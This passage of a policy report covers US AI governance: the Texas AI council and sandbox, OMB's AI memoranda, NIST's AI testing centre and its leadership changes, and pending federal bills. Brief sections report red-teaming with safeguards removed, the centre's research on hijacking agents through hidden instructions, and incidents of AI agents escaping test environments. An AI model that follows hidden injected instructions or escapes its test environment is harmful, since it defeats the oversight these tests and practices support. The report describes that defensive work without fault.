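Following the council's advice probably gives a company no legal protection either. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, the 2025 law that created the council, protects a defendant that discovers its own violation by following guidelines from "applicable state agencies". Elsewhere the act uses "applicable state agency" for departments that license or regulate businesses. If the council's guidelines did count, a company that ignored them could lose its defence, and the ban seems meant to prevent that kind of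 consequence.

The council works mainly by reporting to the legislature. It is also supposed to publish a study of how Texas regulates AI and to train state and local officials, but the act sets no date for the study or the first report. Texas legislators normally meet for 140 days every second year, and the next regular session starts on 12 January 2027. If the council finished a recommendation in July 2027, legislators would usually take it up in January 2029. Any resulting law would take effect 90 days after the session ended, more than two years after the recommendation, unless a two-thirds vote sped it up. The governor could shorten the wait by calling a special session.

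### The testing programme

The same act requires the Department of Information Resources, which runs the state's technology services, to create a regulatory sandbox, a programme that exempts companies from certain laws while they test AI systems. Reports from the sandbox could give the council more than opinions to work with.

A company applies to the department with a description of its system, an assessment of the system's benefits and its possible effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, a plan for reducing harm, and proof that it complies with any federal AI laws. Both the department and any agency that would normally regulate the business must approve the application. The company can then test the system for up to 36 months without the usual licence, and the department can extend the test for good cause. During the test, neither the Attorney General nor a state agency may punish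 the company for breaking a waived law.

The act's own prohibitions still apply, so a participant may not, for example, design a system to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully. The council or a regulator can recommend removing a participant whose system poses an undue risk to public safety, but the department makes the decision.

Each quarter, a participant must report how its system is performing, how it is reducing risks, and what consumers and others affected have said, which makes 12 reports over 36 months. Suppose a licensing rule is waived so that a company can test software that checks photographs of skin for signs of cancer. If the company's reports showed that the software missed few cancers and that patients understood its advice, legislators would have some evidence that such tools didn't need the rule. If the software became less accurate after an update, the reports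 could show this within months, while a study commissioned by the legislature might take years.

But the participants write the reports and choose the performance measures, and they want the waiver to become permanent. The act does not require independent measurement or a comparison with licensed providers. Companies that expect poor results may never apply. The department must keep trade secrets and other sensitive information confidential. Its yearly report to the legislature need only give the number of participants, the systems' overall performance and impact, and the department's recommendations. The evidence would be stronger if regulators required independent checks of a sample of results as a condition of approval.

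Legislators could also stop the flow of evidence by not funding the programme, without repealing anything. Under the act, a state agency need not carry out a duty in any year for which the legislature has not specifically funded it. The agency must then tell the state's budget board and estimate the cost.

### The two designs compared

Illinois's approach is closer to New York's. It has enacted SB 315, which starts in 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the law with those of New York and California for its focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

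| | New York's DIGIT | Texas's council |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest binding change | Regulation, in a few months | Statute, usually every second year |
| Fastest advice | At any time | At any time |
| Main risk in court | A claim that a regulation exceeds the act, or a federal suit against the act itself | A claim that its advice binds in practice |
| Most useful targets for a company | Draft regulations, its own reporting schedule, the fee formula | Appointments, reports to legislators |

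The Texas council is hard to sue as long as it only advises. If agencies began treating its advice as compulsory, a company could challenge it under both the ban on the council binding anyone and Texas's rulemaking procedure, which a court enforced in the hospital case described earlier. DIGIT could fix such a document by taking comments and adopting it as a rule, but the council could not, because it has no power to adopt rules.

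A company that wanted DIGIT to change a draft regulation would have to argue for the change in its comments, which rivals and campaigners could read and answer. The reporting schedule is more vulnerable to pressure, because a company can negotiate it privately with an office that has few staff.

In Texas, a company would do better to start earlier, by suggesting friendly candidates to the three officials who appoint members. A majority of four is enough to shape a report, and a recommendation against regulation succeeds if legislators leave the law as it is. The company could also apply to the testing programme and ask for a broad waiver, which would be more useful to it than a favourable report because a waiver takes effect without waiting for the legislature.

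## White House memoranda on how federal agencies use AI

Unlike the Texas council, the White House budget office (OMB) can issue binding instructions on how federal agencies use AI, and it has rewritten them in as little as ten weeks. Through contracts, the instructions also affect companies that sell to agencies.

### How a memo binds an agency

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) carries out the president's policies on how the government runs internally. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) traces OMB's authority over agencies' use of AI to two statutes and an executive order. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to take public input and write guidance on preventing bias and other unintended effects. Congress repeated the instruction in 2022 because OMB had not written the guidance. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required OMB to set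 minimum practices for managing risk.

Agencies obey mainly because the president appoints their heads and can dismiss most of them. OMB also reviews agencies' budget requests. Even the Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates independently of the White House, publishes a list of its AI systems because the 2020 act and OMB's memo direct it to, according to its *AI Use Case Inventory*.

Members of the public can rarely sue over a memo. The APA exempts agency management and contracts from notice and comment, and instructions to agencies generally give outsiders no rights to enforce. If an agency relied on untested software to deny a veteran's claim, the veteran could challenge the denial and cite the missing test as evidence of a careless decision. The veteran could not normally sue to make the agency follow the memo. Courts are more willing to intervene when a memo directly harms outsiders.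 After OMB ordered a freeze on federal grants in January 2025, nonprofit groups sued the next day and a judge temporarily blocked the freeze.

### Biden's memo and Trump's replacement

OMB published a draft of its first AI memo for comment on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden's order, so its staff must have started writing it before the order. It issued the final version, M-24-10, on 28 March 2024, more than three years after Congress first asked for it. OMB's technology office led the drafting and borrowed heavily from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 White House paper that drew on years of research and campaigning about harm from automated decisions. Friedler, who worked on both documents, has reason to stress the Blueprint's influence, but they do share some sentences.

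M-24-10 required each agency to appoint a chief AI officer and publish a list of its AI uses. It set stricter rules for AI whose output was a principal basis for decisions affecting people's rights or safety. Agencies had to test such systems in realistic conditions, assess their effects and monitor them in use. For systems that affected rights, they also had to notify people harmed by a decision and let people opt out. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to meet these requirements or stop using the system.

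President Trump revoked Biden's order on taking office and on 23 January 2025 gave OMB 60 days to revise the memo. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, came out 70 days later, on 3 April. OMB prepared it with the White House science office, according to MeriTalk, and published no draft for comment.

The new memo is about a third shorter but keeps the definition of AI, the chief AI officers, the public lists and most of the minimum practices. Agencies must still stop using a system that does not meet those practices. OMB merged the two categories of risky AI into one, called "high-impact" AI. It deleted the words "equity" and "bias" and the duties to notify people and offer an opt-out, though people can still appeal. Langevin (2026) notes in *Who Governs Government AI?* that agencies may now run small pilot projects without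 the full safeguards.

These changes followed a change of administration rather than a new AI capability. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, said that unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated purchasing had slowed agencies' adoption of AI (White House, 2025).

### Reaching companies through contracts

On 3 April 2025, OMB issued a second memo, M-25-22, to replace Biden's September 2024 memo on buying AI. The new memo told agencies to write compliance with the minimum practices into contracts for high-impact systems. Agencies had 200 days to prepare terms on ownership and the use of government data, according to FEDmanager's *New White House AI Guidance Focuses on American Products, Reviewing Risk*.

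OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, reaches further into the products companies sell. OMB issued it on 11 December 2025 to carry out Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI". Under the order, a language model that the government buys must answer factual questions truthfully, and its developer must not deliberately build in partisan judgements that the user did not ask for. OMB describes no public consultation in the memo.

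If the Labor Department buys a chatbot from a reseller, M-26-04 requires it to ask for the developer's acceptable-use policy, a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, user guides, and a way to report biased answers. The contract should describe these requirements as material to eligibility and payment, so a reseller that knowingly makes false statements about the model might face a fraud claim. If an employee reports a biased answer and the reseller refuses to correct it, the department can end the contract for default. But the reseller may be unable to fix the model without help from the developer, which may have no contract with the department.

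Hickok (2026) objects that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and does too little about existing contracts. Agencies need to amend those contracts only where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. Agencies therefore rely largely on the seller's own tests to judge whether a chatbot is neutral, unless they have staff who can run other tests.

A company that does not sell to the government has no duties under these memos. Some developers may still apply the federal terms to all their customers because maintaining a separate version costs money.

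The government can also pressure AI developers by refusing to buy from them. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its systems be used for autonomous lethal weapons or surveillance of Americans. Trump then ordered agencies to remove Anthropic's tools within six months, and the company was fighting the label in court in April 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026).

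Military systems fall outside OMB's AI memos. In June 2026 Trump issued a separate memo that requires companies to get approval before altering models the military uses (Chen, 2026, *Trump's latest memo puts 'most advanced AI in the world'*, Engadget). The requirement protects the military from unexpected changes, but it could delay improvements and security fixes.

### The chief AI officers' council

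M-25-21 gave OMB 90 days to convene a council of agency chief AI officers that expires after five years, according to GovCIO's *White House Releases New Memos on AI Acquisition, Innovation*. Companies have no seats on the council. Biden's memo had provided for a similar one.

The council coordinates agencies' use of AI and is supposed to produce shared templates, technical resources and examples of good practice, so it mainly helps agencies carry out OMB's instructions. Friedler and Selbst give the council no role in their account of how OMB wrote the memos, and OMB does not mention it in M-26-04.

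The council is also poorly placed to criticize the memos, because OMB chairs it and its members work for agencies that must obey OMB. Langevin found that some chief AI officers are career officials with their own staff, while others are temporary or combine the role with unrelated work. The council could still be useful if its members told OMB which required tests had failed to catch problems.

### What agencies have done

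Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports 3,611 uses in the 2025 inventory, 105 per cent more than in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the increase at 69 per cent because it uses a higher total for 2024. Both figures somewhat overstate the spread of AI, since clearer instructions from OMB also led agencies to report more. According to FedScoop, NASA's list grew from about 18 uses to 425. That growth is more than a quarter of the increase Brookings reports.

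Agencies classed 445 of their 2025 AI uses as high-impact. According to Brookings, more than 85 per cent of the high-impact systems already in operation lacked some of the information OMB requires about tests, monitoring, appeals or other safeguards, though the safeguards themselves may have been in place. Agencies also had until April 2026 to meet the new memo's requirements, as FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* notes. But M-24-10 had already set a December 2024 deadline for most of the same practices, so agencies had plenty of time to prepare.

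Some agencies published no list. The Small Business Administration published none for 2021 to 2024, despite legal requirements, and released its first in March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*.

An agency can also avoid the safeguards by deciding that a system is not high-impact. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 lists. Of those that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024, 175 kept the stricter classification and 32 lost it, including nine that the Justice Department uses in law enforcement. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI's output was not "the principal basis" for a decision. Even where that is true, the person who formally makes the decision may rely heavily on a program that ranks the cases. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026)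 reports that in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category too. Such advice can narrow the memo's reach without OMB amending it.

Friedler and Selbst point out that OMB has one small technology office and cannot supervise thousands of systems. It therefore mostly asks for steps that are easy to check, such as completing an assessment, and leaves agencies to judge whether the AI is good enough. GAO can expose failures but cannot order OMB or an agency to fix them.

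### Fast revision and technical currency

OMB replaced its main AI memo in 70 days, about as fast as anyone could expect of a small office, but it did much worse at keeping its guidance technically current.

M-24-10 set a deadline for safeguards 24 months after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. M-25-21 soon replaced it and moved the deadline to April 2026, more than 40 months after ChatGPT's release. Agencies that had met the first deadline may have kept their safeguards, but the others got more time.

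| Memo | Issued | Public draft | Main reason for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-24-10 | March 2024 | Yes | Two statutes and Biden's order |
| M-25-21 and M-25-22 | April 2025 | No | New administration |
| M-26-04 | December 2025 | No | Trump's order against "woke AI" |

A more direct test came in April 2026, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that found large numbers of software vulnerabilities. The White House discussed using it in government while still trying to blacklist the company, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Barbaccia told interested parties that OMB was working with developers and intelligence agencies on safeguards before possibly releasing a modified version to agencies, but an OMB spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that no policy changes were under way. OMB dealt with this new capability through private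 talks, although it could respond quickly to a new president.

Privacy is a similar case. In January 2025, three months before M-25-21, GAO convened 12 experts and asked them about AI's risks to personal data. A year later, OMB's guidance fully addressed only two of ten challenges they had raised, according to GAO's *OMB Action Needed to Address Privacy-Related Gaps in Federal Guidance* (2026). GAO had not published the panel's findings when OMB wrote the memo, though it had reported similar risks before. GAO recommended updating the guidance or sharing more information, perhaps through the chief AI officers' council. OMB did not comment on the draft report.

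OMB's memos need fewer technical updates than a law with a fixed computing threshold, because their definition of AI and their duties to test and monitor cover both simple statistical formulas and software agents. But agencies still have to know what to test. A test that suits a chatbot may miss the ways a software agent with access to email and payment systems can go wrong.

M-25-22 invites agencies to consider contract terms that require updated disclosures when a vendor adds new AI features. With such a term, a product change would trigger a new review without a new memo. However, GAO found in April 2026 that key agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, which makes good contract terms harder to reuse, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*.

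### Control by the president

The case for presidential control is that voters know whom to hold responsible. A president who wants agencies to adopt AI faster, or to stop offering opt-outs, can order the change and defend it at the next election. An unelected independent panel could block that choice. Congress also limits what a president can change. The 2020 act covers discrimination, so OMB could not drop the subject altogether when it rewrote Biden's memo.

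The case against relying on these memoranda is that a new president can discard expert work without showing that anything was wrong with it. OMB took public comments on M-24-10 but removed the notification and opt-out duties a year later without publishing a draft. Evidence that agencies had found these duties useless or too expensive would have made the change easier to defend. Few voters will choose a president based on such details, so elections are a weak check on these changes.

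Much of the expertise survived. The main structure of M-24-10 is still in force, and Lynne Parker, a senior official in Trump's science office in 2025, had also worked there under Biden. Friedler and Selbst suggest the new officials may also have wanted to avoid repeating the work of writing a memo and taking comments.

The loss of staff may matter more than the changes to the text. Agencies advertised 318 technical jobs requiring AI skills in 2024, but only about 160 full-time jobs requiring AI expertise between the start of 2025 and the Brookings report in April 2026. Many specialists hired under Biden were still on probation when Trump began cutting the workforce, which made them easier to dismiss, though Brookings could not establish how many left. A later president could restore the opt-out in a ten-week revision, but replacing the staff who can tell whether an agency's tests work would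 take much longer.

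## The federal AI testing centre at NIST

Some of the federal government's strongest AI specialists work in a small centre at NIST, the Commerce Department's standards laboratory. They test new models, often before release, and write guidelines on how others should test them. The centre cannot order a company to do anything. It has had three names in three years, and during 2026 the White House took much closer control of it.

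### Three names

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 on President Biden's instructions (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). In August 2024 the institute signed agreements on research and testing with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk. It also worked with its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute, to test models before their release.

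In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the centre the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that earlier officials had used national security as a guise for censorship and regulation. The new name dropped the word "safety", but the testing continued, with a focus on what the department calls demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The staff's current tasks, listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also include comparing American and foreign models, looking for hidden flaws in foreign ones, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The last task could conflict with the testing, since the same office examines a company's models and argues for lighter rules on its products.

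President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the centre 17 tasks. One was to publish, "as appropriate", evaluations of how closely Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points. The plan also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework, which Colorado's 2024 law treated as evidence of reasonable care. In March 2026, slides by NIST (2026) still listed a revised framework as future work.

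The centre took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an order that the executive branch replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reported the order in autumn 2026. The change was mostly in vocabulary, and the 17 tasks still apply, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*.

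An executive order of 2 June 2026 affected the centre's work more than either change of name did. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to build a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. Those agencies also decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and the NSA's director decides when to share results with developers and researchers, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026). The only evaluations on CAISSI's task list are unclassified. The Wall Street Journal reported that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

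### What the companies agree to

The centre tests American models under voluntary agreements. According to NIST's slides, it gets access to models before and after release, and the company waives its terms of service so that testers can try to break through the model's safeguards. In return, the centre shares its results with the company in confidence so that the company can improve its safeguards.

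On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That is about two a month since the first agreements in August 2024. The total doesn't show how thorough the evaluations were.

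Developers often supply models with reduced safeguards or none. Most released models refuse dangerous requests. If a tester asks one to write malicious software and it refuses, the tester learns only that the refusal works. A version without safeguards shows what the model could do for someone who got round the refusal.

The agreements are voluntary, and no law requires a company to hand over a particular model, remove its safeguards before testing, or delay a release because of what the testers find. The June order still only asks companies to volunteer their models up to 30 days before wider release, down from a reported 90 in an earlier draft, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

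A test result can still have consequences if someone with power acts on it. The centre has agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, to support evaluations of AI products the government is considering buying. A poor result there could cost a company sales. The centre also chairs a taskforce of experts from agencies including the NSA and the departments of Energy, Homeland Security and Defense, who can take part in tests and use the findings in their own agencies.

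The centre's technical work may have little influence on government decisions. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The centre seems to have tested one of them only days before it went offline, and the centre's director was reportedly briefed on its technical capabilities. But *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, attributes the outcome to a struggle among White House staff, cabinet members and business leaders, in which the evaluations apparently had little influence. This account relies partly on unnamed sources.

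Transformer also notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their recent models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. The British testers may have found more, but companies choose what to publish and the centre's results are confidential, so its findings could have led to fixes that were never made public.

### Money, staff and the consortium

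The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Transformer puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernizing technology. It puts the British institute's funding at almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff.

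The centre's staff are good, though. They include Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI. They have built some of their own testing tools, so they do not depend entirely on what companies tell them. To study hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, they copied an office software suite and filled it with thousands of realistic files and data points. They also built a system that generates attacks and repeatedly varies the most successful ones, to measure how much effort it takes to break a given model. The staff concluded that standard security tests often make models look safer than they are, because real attackers adapt.

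In December 2025 the centre was recruiting through federal hiring, guest-researcher posts and partnerships with non-profits, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. Guest-researcher posts can bring in specialists whom a federal salary would not attract, but some guest researchers may keep ties to an outside employer. By 30 September 2026 all six teams were marked as not hiring. One team still took part in a research fellowship programme, run with the National Academies, that takes applications twice a year. Employees must be US citizens, which excludes many people who work in AI.

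Outside organisations provide some of what the staff cannot. More than 290 belonged to the NIST AI Consortium in March 2026, under a joint research agreement. Separate agreements cover research groups such as METR and RAND and the data company Scale AI. Agreements of this kind let the centre use private tests and see company data on how AI is spreading. Under the AI Action Plan, NIST was to use the consortium to develop new ways of measuring AI, and in spring 2026 it was planning a "re-envisioned" version of the consortium.

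The consortium gives the centre knowledge it couldn't afford to buy, but it also lets companies help design the tests their products will face. It has so many members that no single company can easily steer it, though a preference shared by many of them is harder to resist. If most of the developers favoured tests that are cheap to run, the centre's staff would need independent evidence to argue for expensive ones.

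OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. It may want a competent tester, or it may prefer voluntary testing to a regulator with legal powers. Congress would control the centre's funding, so OpenAI could not punish an unwelcome result by cutting it, whereas a company could stop paying a private verifier under SB 813.

### How long the guidelines take

No law requires the centre to take public comments on its guidelines, but it usually does. NIST's running list of the centre's work includes no final version of either of the first two of the four drafts considered here.

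| Guideline | Subject | Draft | Comments closed or close | Final by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1 | Preventing misuse of powerful models | July 2024, revised January 2025 | March 2025 | No |
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark tests | 30 January 2026 | 31 March 2026 | No |
| SP 2400-102e2026 | Attacks on machine-learning systems | 9 November 2026 | 18 December 2026 | Comments open |
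| SP 2400-801 | How much AI improves what people can do | 24 November 2026 | 22 February 2027 | Comments open |

AI 800-1 has been a draft for more than two years, longer than the FDA took to finalize its advice on updating medical devices. A state or hospital that wanted to write the guideline into a contract would have to cite a draft from January 2025, which the centre could replace or abandon. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they approach national standards, but a company can more easily dismiss a document that NIST hasn't finished.

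AI 800-2 is for technical staff who run tests. It covers choosing a test that suits the question, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked readers which practices were missing or wrong and gave them 60 days to reply. The centre does not plan to publish the replies, though they may be subject to disclosure, so outsiders may lack a record of who asked for each change. They lack the same record for the FDA's guidance.

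NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the guideline SP 2400-801, which has a 90-day comment period. The Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model on 16 June 2026 and GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 59 days later. A developer on that schedule would release a new model before the comment period closed.

Still, a guideline about testing methods goes out of date more slowly than a list of dangerous models would. "Uplift" means the difference between what people can do with an AI model and what similar people can do without it. A researcher might measure it by giving half of a group of biology students a model and the other half only a search engine, then comparing how far each half gets with a laboratory task. That design would also work for next year's model. The tasks would need replacing sooner, and so would advice written for chatbots, since agents that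 act on their own may need little help from the person using them.

The centre can move faster when the subject is urgent. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that NIST, CISA and the NSA issued ten voluntary practices in October 2026 for preparing for and handling escapes of AI agents from test environments, after a series of such incidents. Another part of NIST had held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May, with more than 400 participants, but did not publish its report until 2 November, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). That was about two weeks after the practices came out. The report lists updating NIST's general guidelines on incident response as future work.

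Regular editions also help keep guidance current. The draft on attacks against machine-learning systems has the year in its number and follows a March 2025 edition. The new draft concentrates on attacks against agents, according to NIST (2026). Readers know another edition will come, and the authors can leave a doubtful point for it instead of delaying the whole text.

The centre is quickest at evaluations. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, and the centre and its British counterpart published a preliminary assessment the same month. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. A few engineers can test one model in days or weeks, but to finish a guideline, the staff have to settle what everybody should do. The centre's small teams have been trying to do this while their leaders kept changing.

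### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to lead the centre. According to Transformer, the White House removed him four days into the job, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, which was then fighting the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. But Commerce officials told Mitchell that Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department decided to "move in a different direction" and picked Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

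The two accounts differ on whether Burns had started, but in both he lost the job within days and nobody criticized his technical ability. Concern about his former employer would be understandable, since he would have overseen tests of Anthropic's models and its rivals'. A cautious department might have barred him from decisions about Anthropic, but removing him went much further. It also gives other researchers reason to think that having worked for the wrong company may end a government career, in a field where most of the best candidates have worked for one of a few companies.

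Fall announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in early May. Later that month, the department removed the section of its website describing them and gave no explanation.

In June, administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Gizmodo. Officials were worried that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman replied only that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda.

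Some secrecy may be justified, since a detailed report on what a model can attack might help an attacker. But on 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, asking that publication continue as far as possible. He argued that the findings help outside researchers and warn businesses about flaws in Chinese models. His letter is useful evidence because he supported the administration's wider aims, including the NSA's role.

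The pause was not complete, since NIST's list includes assessments of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which Chinese companies released after the order. Every assessment of a particular model that it lists from after the 2025 renaming is of a Chinese model. One possible reason is favouritism towards American companies, but a simpler one is that the agreements keep American results confidential, while the Action Plan asks for reports on Chinese models. Either way, the public learns about the flaws of foreign models but very little about the American models that most Americans use.

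Fall resigned on 20 July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a new director within weeks. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head.

On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick about the turnover and the missing reports. In the letter, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Khanna said that the centre had stopped reporting whether Chinese models spread propaganda or censor answers, although the president's plan had asked for this. He also said the White House had ousted Fall, whereas the department said Fall had resigned. He asked for answers by 1 September.

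In October the administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. A Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier, which would be about when Burns lost the job. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions were made. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by 8 November the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The centre still had no permanent director.

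Critics fear that the White House could alter or play down findings to suit the technology industry, but nobody has identified a case of this. Events so far look more like political control than capture by industry, especially since the first person to suffer from it came from a leading AI company. The record is mixed on the signs of political capture set out earlier. Officials removed a leader, restricted publication and seem to have dropped the subject of Chinese propaganda without giving a technical reason. But Burns was removed before he had reached any findings, unwelcome or not.

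Others argue that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Britain gives this view some support. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI, and the institute appears to have more influence across its government than the American centre has. But it also has far more staff and money, and companies publicly credit its discoveries. Officials find it harder to quietly overrule an adviser whose work outsiders can check. If CAISI gains access to the White House but loses the freedom to publish, only the officials it advises will know whether they followed its advice.

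Working more closely with the NSA also carries a risk for NIST, whose reputation suffered when it previously relied on the agency for cryptographic guidance.

### The bills before Congress

Commerce secretaries have been able to rename the centre, change its tasks and replace its head partly because no statute defines its work. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee took up in June 2026, would write the centre's existing role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Transformer that with $20 million the centre could do roughly what it does now, a little better. Committee members wanted to provide more money, but House rules stopped them from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The draft Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million and move the centre out of NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department.

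By December 2026 attention had moved to three stronger bills, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. That is a change from the FRONTIER Act's first version, introduced in July, which aimed for uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

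The regulator would do different work under each bill, so it would need different staff, who would face different pressures. The last two columns of the table are inferences from the powers in each bill.

| Bill | Main difference | Staff it would need | Where pressure would fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan's revision) | No binding federal safety standards | People who can judge evaluations and company reports | Whoever carries out the evaluations |
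| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Approval before an advanced model's release | Enough testers to decide quickly on every model | The official who approves or refuses |
| SAFE AI Act (draft by Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Evaluators willing to work at a company for long periods | The evaluators themselves |

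MONITOR would make the greatest demands on staffing. The centre managed about two evaluations a month when a late result held nobody up. Under a licensing system, every week of delay would cost the developer money, and the developer would complain to the White House and Congress. An understaffed regulator would have to choose between approving models it had not properly tested and holding up releases. Conflict-of-interest rules would also matter most here, since a single approval could be worth a great deal to a company that might later offer the official a job. A licensing office would need rules on later employment, which SB 1047 left out, as well as on shareholdings.

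Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would see far more than the centre's testers do now, including models that a company uses only internally. They would also work alongside the company's engineers every day, so capture through a shared outlook would be a particular risk. The bill would make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, which would give companies a reason to be careful even if an evaluator missed something.

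An advisory panel would be most useful for the SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth, because there is no settled way to measure that growth and the companies hold most of the data. Its members would need access to those data, fixed terms and a duty to publish their reasons, so that an official who rejected their advice would have to explain why. A panel would add less to MONITOR's individual approvals, where it might slow decisions.

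All three have little time left. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so if the president signed it in June 2027, they would start in December 2028.

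## NIST's cryptographic guidance and the flawed random number generator

NIST's AI testers have written guidance for only a few years, but its cryptographers have done so since the 1970s. In 2006 the cryptographers recommended a random number generator that the NSA had designed and could probably predict. They kept it on their list for six years after outside researchers publicly explained the danger. In 2016 NIST began an open competition for a new set of encryption standards, which took almost eight years.

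### How a recommendation becomes compulsory

NIST publishes its cryptographic texts mainly in two forms, according to its report NISTIR 7977 (NIST, 2016). Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS) define basic components such as ciphers. The Commerce secretary approves them, and a statute makes them mandatory for federal systems outside national security. Special publications give guidelines on using those components and sometimes specify further algorithms. NIST issues them without the secretary's approval or a notice in the Federal Register.

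NIST special publications are recommendations in name only. Congress gave NIST the job of writing security guidelines for civilian agencies, and OMB Circular A-130 tells agencies to apply them unless OMB says otherwise. An agency that ignores them is therefore disobeying OMB, as it would be by ignoring OMB's AI memos.

NIST's guidance affects companies through product validation. Agencies must buy encryption products that have passed tests under another standard, FIPS 140, and the tests accept only approved algorithms, including those in special publications. A company that wants to sell encrypted phones to the Department of Veterans Affairs must use a random number generator from NIST's list, even if it knows of a better one. As with the AI memos, many sellers would rather not maintain a separate government version, so NIST's choices often end up in products sold worldwide.

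### Two points on a curve

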